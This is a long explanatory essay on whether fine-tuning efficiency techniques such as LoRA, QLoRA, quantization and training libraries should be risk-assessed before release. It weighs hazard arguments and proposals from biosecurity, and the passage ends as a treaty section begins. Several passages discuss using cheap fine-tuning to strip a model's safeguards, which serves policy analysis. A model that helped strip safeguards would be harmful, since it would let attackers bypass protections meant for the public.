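# Should techniques that make AI models cheap to modify be assessed for risk before release?

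## How adapters, quantization and training libraries make models cheap to change

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Nearly all of its abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during a long and expensive first round of training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

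Altering a large AI model used to take a cluster of servers. Since 2021, researchers have published a series of enabling techniques (methods or software libraries that make it cheaper to run or change AI models). One person with one graphics card can now alter a model with tens of billions of weights in about a day. Most people who do this want something ordinary, such as a model that writes in a company's house style. The same techniques can also help someone remove a model's safeguards, meaning anything its developer built in to make it refuse harmful requests or lack harmful knowledge.

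Governments and AI companies increasingly ask for powerful models to be assessed for risk before release. The assessment is a written judgement of possible harms that can change what is released or how. They hardly ever ask for one of a technique, and people disagree about whether they should. Some want techniques assessed too, and some would go further and restrict efficiency research by treaty. Opponents either think assessing models is enough or expect any review of techniques to be useless or harmful. Much of the disagreement depends on how much these techniques save, and for whom.

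### Why changing a model takes more memory than running it

A model converts text into rows of numbers. Each layer multiplies those rows by matrices, which are large grids of weights, and passes the result to the next layer. The graphics card, or GPU, does the multiplying, and running the model needs little more than enough memory on the card to hold the weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 65 billion weights, also called parameters, takes up 130 GB. A high-end consumer card has 24 GB of memory, and a professional workstation card has 48 GB.

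Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. At each step, the software feeds the model some examples and measures how far its output is from the desired output. It works backwards through the layers to calculate each weight's gradient, a number that shows which way to change the weight to reduce the error, and how strongly the error would respond. Another piece of software, the optimizer, then adjusts the weights. The most common optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every weight. Machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that these averages often take 32 bits each, even when the weights take 16.

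Training therefore takes 12 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the optimizer's two averages. For 65 billion parameters, that comes to 780 GB. *QLoRA*, a 2023 paper by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues that is mostly about reducing this memory use, gives a figure of "more than 780 GB" for LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta. It is "more than" because the sum leaves out the intermediate results that the software must keep for the backward pass.

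PyTorch's *Finetune LLMs on your own consumer hardware*, a guide from the makers of the most widely used training software, gives a higher count of 16 bytes per parameter, including 12 for the optimizer. That would put the 65-billion-parameter model above a terabyte. The extra 4 bytes match the size of the 32-bit master copy of the weights that some set-ups keep. On either count, the job needs at least seventeen 48 GB cards. On the lower count, the optimizer's averages take up two thirds of the memory and the model itself only a sixth.

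### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to avoid most of that overhead. Their method freezes the original weights, so that these need no gradients and no optimizer state, and places a pair of small matrices beside each large one. Training changes only the small pair, the low-rank adapter. In the notation of the QLoRA paper, a layer then computes

Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

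where X is the input, W the frozen matrix and s a fixed scaling number. If W has h rows and o columns, then L₁ has h rows and r columns, and L₂ has r rows and o columns. The number r is the rank. The user picks it, and picks it small.

A W of 8,192 by 8,192, a typical size in a model of this class, holds 67,108,864 weights. At rank 16, L₁ and L₂ each hold 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, so training changes 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% of the original count. At 12 bytes per trained number, full fine-tuning of W takes 805 MB of memory. With an adapter, the frozen W takes 134 MB, and L₁ and L₂ together take about 3 MB.

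Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs to take on a new task is much simpler than the model itself, so a low-rank matrix can express it. In their tests on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. One of the two small matrices starts as all zeros, so their product is also zero and training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the user can permanently add L₁L₂ to W, and the altered model runs no slower than the original.

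For GPT-3, the method cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The 1.2 TB baseline used about 7 bytes per parameter, less than the 12-byte sum. The method also cut the file that records the change from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 take up 354 GB when stored as one base model plus a hundred adapters, compared with 35 TB as full copies.

What LoRA cannot do is shrink the frozen weights, and for the 65-billion-parameter model those still take 130 GB.

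### Quantization

Quantization reduces that remainder by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the software uses a list of sixteen numbers between −1 and 1. It divides a group of weights by the largest absolute value in the group, called the scale, then replaces each result with the nearest number on the list and stores that number's position. To recover a weight, it looks up the number at the stored position and multiplies it by the scale.

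A toy example in the conference slides of Dettmers and colleagues also shows the damage from quantization. With only four allowed values (−1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1), the numbers 10, −3, 5 and 4 come back as 10, 3, 5 and 5, so −3 has changed sign. Allowing sixteen values reduces the error greatly but doesn't eliminate it.

One unusually large weight can make quantization inaccurate, because it sets the scale for the whole matrix and crowds the ordinary weights into a few positions near zero. Block-wise quantization limits the harm by splitting the matrix into blocks, 64 weights each in QLoRA, and giving each block its own scale. The scales take extra storage. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per parameter, one-eighth more than the four bits used for the weight itself.

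Double quantization removes most of that overhead by quantizing the scales as well. Each scale shrinks to 8 bits, and each group of 256 scales shares one 32-bit scale. The overhead falls to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per parameter. This saves about 3 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model, which matters on a GPU with only 48 GB of memory.

The QLoRA paper's other refinement is how it spaces the sixteen values. Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so Dettmers and colleagues put the values close together near zero and further apart at the ends. They call the result 4-bit NormalFloat.

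### Putting the two together

QLoRA trains low-rank adapters on top of a model whose weights are stored in 4 bits each and stay fixed. The software unpacks each weight matrix to 16 bits per weight before multiplying by it, and computes gradients only for the adapters. At half a byte each, 65 billion weights take about 33 GB.

The slides itemise memory for all three approaches, in bits per parameter, and the table scales those items to 65 billion parameters.

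| In GPU memory | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 16 bits | 16 bits | 4 bits |
| Gradients | 16 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Optimizer state | 64 bits | 0.8 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.4 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Sum | 96 bits | 17.6 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Total at 65 billion parameters | 780 GB | 143 GB | 45.5 GB |

(The slides give the QLoRA total as 5.2 bits, but the items add up to 5.6.) The QLoRA paper estimates that this model needs 45.0 GB of memory when it processes one 512-token text at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. That fits on a 48 GB card with little to spare.

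Longer texts can briefly push memory use above what the card holds, which crashes the training run. Paged optimizers prevent this by using a feature of NVIDIA's software to move the optimizer state into the computer's ordinary memory when the card runs out, and back when the optimizer needs it. Dettmers and colleagues estimate that a 33-billion-parameter model needs 24.7 GB, slightly more than a 24 GB consumer card holds, so it fits only with paging. They found that paging did not slow training for 65-billion-parameter models at a batch size of 16, but left open when it would.

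### How close the cheap methods come

This saving does not seem to make the models worse. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of LLaMA on two datasets, using both QLoRA and 16-bit LoRA, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The average score was 53.1% with QLoRA and 53.0% with LoRA. For models of the same size trained on the same dataset, the scores differed by up to 1.4 points, in both directions, which looks like noise.

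That comparison is between two kinds of adapter. The claim that QLoRA also matches full fine-tuning is based on tests of much smaller models. On T5, a family of Google models, QLoRA came within about a point of full fine-tuning at every size up to 3 billion parameters, sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. At 11 billion, full fine-tuning scored 62.0 in earlier work and QLoRA scored 60.9. In the abstract, the QLoRA team claims full 16-bit performance without qualification, but in the limitations section they acknowledge that they did not establish parity at 33 and 65 billion parameters because the comparison would have cost too much.

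Later work has filled in much of this for LoRA. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's weights) separately for every condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as every layer had adapters. Hu and colleagues had put them only on the attention matrices, which turns out to weaken results. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could absorb, and in some cases when each training step processed many examples at once.

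In reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a problem and receives a score, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines suggests this is because the scores carry little information. If each attempt yields about one bit (right or wrong), 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million trainable numbers. The result matters because developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through hard problems.

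The largest direct comparison comes from Baseten, a company that hosts models for customers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine models and four customer datasets. In all 72 matched comparisons, fully fine-tuned models predicted text held back from training at least as well as LoRA models did. But LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the gap was smaller for larger models. On the customers' actual tasks, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning.

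LoRA does not always match full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning scored 84.6% at sorting safe prompts from unsafe ones, while LoRA scored 82.6%. Some of that gap probably comes from the learning rates, which were fixed in advance. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower than it did at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure, so two models that tie on a benchmark may behave differently elsewhere.

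For most fine-tuning, an adapter works almost as well as updating all of the model's weights. Full fine-tuning is more likely to be worth its higher cost when the model needs to learn a large new body of knowledge.

### What stays expensive

QLoRA needs about a seventeenth of the memory that full fine-tuning does, but it reduces the arithmetic by only about a third. Full fine-tuning requires three multiplications for each matrix: one in the forward pass, one to carry the error back to the layer below, and one to compute the weight's own gradient. LoRA skips only the last. For an N by N matrix, Thinking Machines counts 2N² + 6NR operations with LoRA, where R is the rank, and 3N² with full fine-tuning. For the 8,192-wide matrix at rank 16, LoRA therefore needs 67% of the operations that full fine-tuning does.

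Even this third does not reliably save time. Hu and colleagues reported a 25% speed-up on GPT-3, but O'Neill and colleagues measured almost the same number of seconds per step for both methods. Unpacking 4-bit weights before every multiplication also adds work. The techniques mainly let a small machine do, slowly, a job it could not do before. The best QLoRA chatbot of 2023, with 65 billion parameters, took 24 hours to fine-tune on a single professional graphics card.

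Adapters also don't remove the need for training data, and the quality of that data matters more than its quantity. In the QLoRA experiments, training on about 9,000 conversations written by volunteers produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000 examples sampled from a standard collection. Enlarging a dataset or training on it for more passes changed MMLU scores by at most half a point, while switching datasets changed them by up to eight points. The 9,000 conversations were free to download. Data costs almost nothing when a good public dataset like this exists, but otherwise someone has to make one.

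The expertise required is harder to estimate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to its settings than full fine-tuning, especially to the learning rate, and the safety-classification result is consistent with this. But O'Neill and colleagues found that one learning rate worked well for LoRA on every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with almost no loss compared with tuning it for each case. They put the best LoRA rate at about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines had put it at ten times. Experts still disagree about the theory, but a beginner who copies a published recipe will usually get a decent result.

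### What a library adds to a method

Beginners get these recipes through software. Turning the equations in the QLoRA paper into a program that runs fast on a GPU takes specialist skill. Dettmers and colleagues did that work themselves in an open-source library called bitsandbytes, and connected it to Transformers, a widely used library for loading models that the company Hugging Face maintains. After that, as PyTorch's guide shows, users could load a model in 4 bits by switching on one option. The guide includes a notebook that fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on a GPU that Google lends for free, using about 10 GB of memory. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* similarly turns the Thinking Machines findings into simple instructions for the company's own training library.

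Libraries also make methods work together, which can be the harder part. In early 2024, QLoRA and FSDP, a method that splits one model across several graphics cards, were both public but could not be combined. *Enabling 70B Finetuning on Consumer GPUs* (Warner, Whitaker and Turgutlu, 2024) explains why. FSDP could split only numbers in one family of formats, while most libraries stored quantized weights in another, and a careless conversion would have turned the weights into random values. Splitting the model also lost the information needed to unpack the quantized weights. The fixes required no new ideas in machine learning, but they made it possible to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model with two high-end consumer cards and about 128 GB of ordinary memory.

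The choice of software library alone can greatly change how much GPU memory fine-tuning needs. *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes a test by KVCache-AI, a team that builds such libraries. The team ran one LoRA job on a 14-billion-parameter model through three libraries, with the same data and settings. The job used 32.1 GB of GPU memory with Hugging Face's default software, 9.6 GB with Unsloth and 6.1 GB with the team's own library, which was also the fastest. The fivefold difference came from engineering, including the use of ordinary memory for parts of the model that the other libraries kept on the GPU.

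### The hardware now needed

The same team applied this to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most weights sit in many separate sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. KVCache-AI ran those sub-networks on the computer's main processor and the rest of the model on the GPUs. Fine-tuning with LoRA then took about 70 GB of GPU memory, against a theoretical 1,400 GB to hold the whole model there. In the notes, KVCache-AI advertises using two to four RTX 4090s, which are consumer cards. At least three would be needed with the standard 24 GB each, and the team's evaluation machine had two 48 GB versions.

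This is cheap only in relative terms. The machine also needed 1.2 to 1.3 TB of ordinary memory, which no home computer has, and it processed about 40 tokens per second, so a single pass through a dataset of five million tokens takes around 34 hours. A small firm, a university group or a determined individual with money to spend could manage that.

A single card is not enough for models above that size. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 4-bit form in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights alone take about 1.4 TB. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with LoRA on this model, using 64 of NVIDIA's GB300 data-centre chips and software that was ready on the day the model came out. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7% in twelve hours.

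These techniques reduced the hardware needed to modify a model of a given size, but the largest models also grew, so not everyone can modify every open-weight model. Someone with one 48 GB GPU can still modify a 65-billion-parameter model in a day, but much stronger models are now available to download.

### A paper, a library and a model

Assessing a technique could mean assessing a paper, working code or fine-tuned models. The QLoRA project released all three together, including 32 models.

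A paper describing a technique has no effect until someone implements it. The technique can then be applied to models the researchers have never seen. Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on the language models of 2021, and five years later engineers were using it on Kimi K3. A reviewer who read the LoRA paper before publication would have had to guess at such uses. Dettmers and colleagues did include a short statement on impacts in their paper, calling fine-tuning a dual-use technology.

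Training libraries keep changing after they are released. Support for splitting quantized models across GPUs came in separate updates to bitsandbytes and at least four Hugging Face libraries, so there was no single release date on which a reviewer could have intervened. A library's maintainers can change the next version, but not the copies people already have. The code contains no knowledge of chemistry or hacking, and a tester would have to choose a model to use it on before measuring its dangers.

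An assessor can test a model by asking it questions, recording the answers, fine-tuning it and asking again. Testing an adapter file is less straightforward. A 35 MB adapter is useless alone, but anyone with the matching base model can load it and get a different model, which an assessor can test like any other.

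## The case for assessing methods before release

The fullest argument that cheap fine-tuning is dangerous comes from *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023). Its examples include LoRA and QLoRA, which was published the same year. "Downloadable" here means open-weight.

"Hazard" has a narrow meaning in that title. It comes from a formula that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took over from general risk analysis:

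Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and how common the sources of harm are. Exposure is how far people come into contact with them, and vulnerability is how badly that contact harms them. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by building away from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Chan and colleagues deal only with hazard. Risk could still fall while hazard grows if defences improve.

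### Cutting the cost and sharing it

Chan and colleagues divide the research into work that cuts the cost of fine-tuning and work that spreads the cost over more people. The first group includes adapters, quantization, optimizers that store fewer numbers, software that moves parts of a model into ordinary memory, and synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model writes. Adapters don't reduce the cost of data, so synthetic data could matter a good deal to anyone who wants to teach a model something specialised. In 2023 the evidence on synthetic data was mixed. Some researchers found that it improved models, and others that it improved only the look of the models' answers.

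Sharing the cost of a job can make it cheaper for each participant even if the total cost rises. If a job costs twice as much when a hundred people split it equally, each pays 2% of the original price. One way to share is decentralized training, in which volunteers' machines train one model over ordinary internet connections. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, the network was 100 times slower than a data centre's, but training took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Another way is to combine models after training. Researchers have merged a model fine-tuned for a language with one fine-tuned for a task, and the merged model could do the task in that language.

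Large companies can use these techniques too, so small actors may not gain any ground. Chan and colleagues respond that the big developers are short of staff as well as computing power. Anthropic had about 160 employees in July 2023, and a company of that size can pursue only a few projects at once, however cheap each becomes. The open-source community is much larger, so it can pursue more.

In their account, the two kinds of research lead to different harms. Cost cutting helps attackers directly, while cost sharing produces more models that should be tested for dangerous capabilities. Many of these models come from developers who mean no harm, and some come from developers nobody can identify. Testing is slow and expensive because it can take experts in several fields a long time, and a loose collective has no obvious person to pay for it.

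A supporter of reviewing methods could take that second argument further than Chan and colleagues do. One method can produce thousands of modified models, so if evaluators can't keep up with the models, reviewing the method once might take less work. However, evaluators can't tell from the method alone which of those models will be dangerous.

### Why cheaper fine-tuning should mean more attacks

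The argument about attackers takes as its example small groups outside any government that might use chemical weapons. Suppose such a group attacks when the benefit it sees, B, is greater than its cost, C. Groups differ in both, so B − C varies among them, and for most it is far below zero.

Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change B, because what a group hopes to gain from an attack depends on its beliefs and grievances. But it lowers C for the attacker, because a fine-tuned model could coach a group through work it does not fully understand. Chan and colleagues point out that past plots, including those of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, failed because of fairly small mistakes.

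It could also rise, if cheaper fine-tuning helps the people trying to stop the attack. Chan and colleagues think this effect is small. The main defenders are states, which deter attackers by identifying and punishing them, and cheaper fine-tuning doesn't solve the main problem with either step. States struggle to identify attackers mostly because they lack sensors in the right places, and where information processing is the obstacle, they can already afford to build whatever models they need. Punishing attackers is often difficult because they are in another country.

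On balance, then, C falls. If it falls by d, an attack becomes worthwhile for every group whose B − C was between −d and zero. Chan and colleagues predict that more groups will attack than before, but not that any particular group will.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how large d is or how many groups are within d of being able to afford an attack. If a plot costs $200,000 and fine-tuning accounts for $1,000 of that, a method that cuts the $1,000 to $50 reduces the total by less than half a percent. The argument matters in practice only if fine-tuning is a large part of an attack's cost or the attack can't go ahead without it.

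The step about defenders also fits chemical attacks better than hacking. Cheap computing does little to help the police against chemical attacks, but defenders against hacking can use models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Chan and colleagues raise the hacking case themselves and accept that attacks could become more frequent while doing less damage in total. They also limit the chemical example to future models because those of 2023 did not seem to help much, though several generations have come out since.

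### Would the capability become cheap anyway?

Training methods keep improving, so hobbyists will eventually be able to afford capabilities that only rich companies can afford today. Attackers could then train a dangerous model from scratch, without downloading anyone's weights. If that happens soon, cheaper fine-tuning adds little risk.

Chan and colleagues estimate in reply that the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would take roughly 12 years to fall to $1,000. They assume that the cost starts at $100 million and halves every nine months. The 100,000-fold fall would then take about 16.6 halvings, or 149 months. Governments could use the time to develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, for example, or to strengthen liability law.

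The nine-month figure comes from research on image recognition. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a more recent estimate, mostly for language models. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then fitted

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability (no longer an attacker's cost), F is the computation used to train it, k is how much capability extra computation adds, and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. At that rate the computation needed halves every 4.6 months,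 and the 12 years become 6.4.

That number is very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family used for k, Ho and colleagues get anything from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year. Other estimates also vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, compares three with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, which would put the answer between 8 and 11 years. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates only a 1.6-fold improvement a year, but holds the data and the model's size fixed. The fastest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far and averages the trends using subjective weights.

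The table applies four of these rates to the same $100 million. The last column gives the cost of matching GPT-4 in December 2026, 45 months after its release.

| Rate from | Yearly fall | Halving time | Time to reach $1,000 | Cost after 45 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 17.7 months | 24.5 years | $17 million |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 12.5 years | $3.1 million |
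| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 6.4 years | $120,000 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 2.8 years | $21 |

The $21 is hard to believe, and it shows the danger of applying a rate measured on large training runs to tiny ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from an older type of network to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both help more as training runs grow, so someone with $1,000 would have seen costs fall more slowly than a large company did. For that person, the original 12 years may be about right.

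The central estimate of Ho and colleagues, that costs fall six-fold a year, weakens the reply to the objection but does not defeat it. It halves the preparation time, and for anything GPT-4 could do, more than half of that shorter period has already passed. But the period starts again with each new capability, and it is longer if the model that introduces the capability cost more to train. At six-fold a year, the cost of matching a $1 billion training run takes about 1.3 years longer to fall to $1,000 than the cost of matching a $100 million run. The wait is shorter for groups with larger budgets, and one with $100,000 to spend would wait less than four years for a capability that first cost $100 million.

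Using this calculation to defend the review of methods has a more basic problem. The calculation compares altering a downloaded model with building an equivalent one from scratch, so it measures the time society gains when a developer keeps weights private. Withholding a fine-tuning method would affect only the difference between altering a downloaded model with that method and altering it without. That saving is much smaller, and the 12-year figure does not show how long anyone would have to wait for it.

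### What a case for review still needs

Chan and colleagues argue that the hazard exists and recommend more research on safeguards that survive modification, but they do not propose reviewing methods. One of their examples is an early demonstration of a model that is as hard to fine-tune for a chosen harmful task as an untrained model would be. Another is machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Both safeguards are changes that a developer would make to its own model.

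They also list benefits of cheap fine-tuning, though they don't weigh them against the hazard. Academics and independent researchers need it to study how models fail. Speakers of minority languages can adapt a model that its developer would never have adapted for them. Civil-society groups could build their own fact-checking tools instead of relying on what large companies and governments provide.

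Their argument supports a review of methods only if several further premises hold. One is that cost is what holds attackers back. Chan and colleagues say the conclusion follows directly for people who lack only computing power. Other people lack expertise, which Chan and colleagues divide into writing the training code and finding the training data. Tutorials and free libraries have mostly solved the first problem, while the difficulty of finding data varies greatly by subject.

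They also distinguish between removing a model's safeguards and giving it knowledge it never had. Removing safeguards already looked extremely cheap to them in 2023 and needed no rare data. This weakens the case for reviewing new methods, because a cheaper technique can't save an attacker much on something that already costs almost nothing. Adding dangerous knowledge is harder, but the obstacle may be a lack of data, which a better adapter doesn't supply. Reviewing methods would do the most good when an attacker has the data and the motive but can't quite afford the computing.

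A second premise is that reviewers can foresee misuse. LoRA works equally well for building a legal assistant or a phishing tool, so predicting its misuse in 2021 would have meant predicting how people would misuse every open-weight model that followed.

The review must also be able to change the release. Someone needs the authority to ask for changes, and useful changes must be possible, such as publishing a paper without its code. Any delay must last as well, because a review achieves very little if another group is about to publish the same idea.

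### Hagendorff's pre-publication assessments

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) argues that the field should adopt the kind of publication limits that researchers in computer security and biology already discuss. Before publication, authors would describe the foreseeable good and bad effects of their work. If the bad effects outweighed the good, they would have to discuss what might reduce them, and reviewers could reject the paper. Journal editors could delay publication, release the work in stages or restrict it to selected recipients.

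Forbidden knowledge, in his sense, explicitly includes the techniques people use to build harmful applications as well as the applications themselves. He also describes "deskilling", in which ready-made software and how-to guides steadily reduce the expertise that misuse requires. Training libraries later did much the same for fine-tuning, although his own examples are mostly fake images, audio and text.

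His most useful contribution here is a scale of openness. It runs from a bare idea through a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-plain language), a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a finished product. Each step makes the work easier for a stranger to use. A reviewer using this scale can do more than approve or reject a release, and could have approved the QLoRA paper while asking its authors to hold back the software that let beginners use the method.

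Researchers have voluntarily limited or staged their releases. Hagendorff recounts that the creators of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published only its pseudocode, to protect the poker community and online poker companies. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest. So an assessment can change a release, at least when the researchers want it to.

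Hagendorff acknowledges that companies do research without going through journals, and much of the recent work on adapters comes from companies such as Thinking Machines and Baseten. He also notes that academics can post papers to a preprint server, where nobody reviews them thoroughly. When interviewers asked mathematicians whether they would publish a dangerous algorithm, such as one that breaks encryption, they typically said they would post it to a preprint server immediately. Hagendorff also expects some scientists to play down risks so that they can publish. Scientists' reputations depend on publishing, and he has no full answer to how a field should compensate those who hold work back.

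He replies to the complaint that somebody else will publish anyway by saying that somebody else might, and that restraint, like recklessness, can spread by example. This argument is reasonable for an unusual discovery that few people are pursuing, but less persuasive for memory-saving techniques, which many companies and universities need for their ordinary work.

Hagendorff's proposal also has a limit that probably excludes LoRA. He writes that machine learning is mostly a general-purpose technology, so efforts to restrict foundational research are misguided. If any research is restricted, he thinks it should be narrow applied work, such as some work on fake media. His definition of dangerous knowledge is broad enough to include low-rank adapters, but they are about as general as a method can be.

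### Seven categories from biology

US biosecurity policy uses the term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) for life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. In 2007, an American advisory board listed seven kinds of result that should cause concern. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) looks for a counterpart to each in language models.

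| Warning sign in biology | Counterpart in language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Models strengthen disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or vaccination | Models outpace countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software |
| Helps an agent resist treatment or avoid detection | Models behave in ways that developers cannot predict or detect, and come out with weak protection against copying |
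| Makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Models disguise malicious code and produce toxic or false text faster than people can control it |
| Alters the range of hosts an agent can infect | Falling costs widen the range of people who can misuse a model |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | Societies come to depend on models, so abuse does more damage |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models develop new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

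The fifth row is the relevant one for enabling techniques. Grinbaum and Adomaitis support it with research that made small, capable models cheap to reproduce, including a method that further reduced the price of fine-tuning. They also compare the new tools for building language models with the Registry of Standard Biological Parts, a catalogue that made it easier for amateurs to engineer organisms. Cheap methods are therefore part of their argument for bringing AI under DURC.

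The analogy to a virus's host range is looser than it looks. A wider host range means more potential victims, as when a bird virus becomes able to infect people, while the AI version means more potential attackers. Both are worth worrying about, but knowing how to judge whether a virus could jump between species doesn't help an expert judge whether more criminals would use a cheaper adapter.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also apply the categories to the technology as a whole, and conclude that research on generative AI, including language models, can count as DURC. Two new papers on quantization would both fit the fifth row, because both lower costs. To choose between them, a reviewer would need a threshold for how large a saving is too large, which the mapping doesn't provide.

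Grinbaum and Adomaitis leave methods almost entirely out of their recommendations. They want developers to test models for deliberate abuse and accidental harm, check the quality of training data, and add watermarks so that people can recognise machine-written text. They warn against filtering models so heavily that the language becomes sterile, and they want clear rules for sharing responsibility among developers, users and others. None of these recommendations would have the inventor of a fine-tuning technique do anything before publishing it.

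Grinbaum and Adomaitis don't expect much enforcement either. DURC policy works largely through conditions on government funding, but private companies pay for most work on large language models. They accept that the framework would lack "teeth", but consider its symbolic value important because it would show that politicians take the technology seriously.

### Risk sheets for papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika, whose formula Chan and colleagues borrowed, also designed something much closer to an assessment form, a 15-item "x-risk sheet" that researchers fill in about their own paper. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The first half of the sheet covers how the work might make future AI safer, and the second covers whether it also makes AI more capable in general, which could make dangers arrive sooner.

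Question 12 on the form asks whether the work improves or helps research on any of a long list of general abilities, including "efficiency, scalability" and data compression. LoRA and QLoRA would both require a tick. Another question asks authors to name a way their paper could hasten the development of general capabilities or the onset of existential risks.

One of the completed examples assesses even a small enabling technique. It covers the paper that introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the researchers modified Hugging Face's Transformers library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. The sheet records that this contributes to general capabilities research, but that the marginal impact was low because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. Question 12 is left unticked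 for that reason.

This judgement is sensible and took only a few sentences, but it also shows how easily researchers can use such a form to excuse their own work. Almost any efficiency improvement has an alternative that works nearly as well, so each one looks harmless, even when a series of them cuts memory use seventeen-fold. The people who judged the impact to be low also wanted to publish.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the sheets for *safety* papers, to stop researchers from accidentally speeding up AI while trying to make it safer. They did not ask efficiency researchers to complete them. The sheets also fall short of a pre-release risk assessment because the answers don't oblige anyone to delay or withhold anything. An editor could change that by making publication depend on the answers. The questions would need to change too, since they focus on the arrival of more powerful AI and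 barely cover the risk of a criminal fine-tuning an existing model.

### Statements from 2026

More recent support for reviewing research tends to be general. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) recommends looking to biosecurity for ways to control technologies that could do severe harm, and mentions limits on access, publication norms and a culture of responsible research. It leaves open whether such norms should apply to a method that only saves memory.

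*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes how its researchers reviewed their methods for risk before publication. They were studying self-spreading malicious software and recognised that their methods could help someone build it. Conversations with outsiders shaped the review, their plans for controlling access and their decisions about what to publish. They also disclosed the results to the Canadian government. The example shows that researchers can assess a method before release when the danger is in the method itself, though someone who invents a better way to store weights would have no such obvious warning sign.

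Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, goes beyond assessment and argues that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research outright if they wanted to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. Ideally, he would restrict only work that increases general capabilities, but he leaves the exact scope open.

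## The case for restricting efficiency research by treaty

Barnett had already helped draft one possible version of such a restriction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Barnett and the three co-authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

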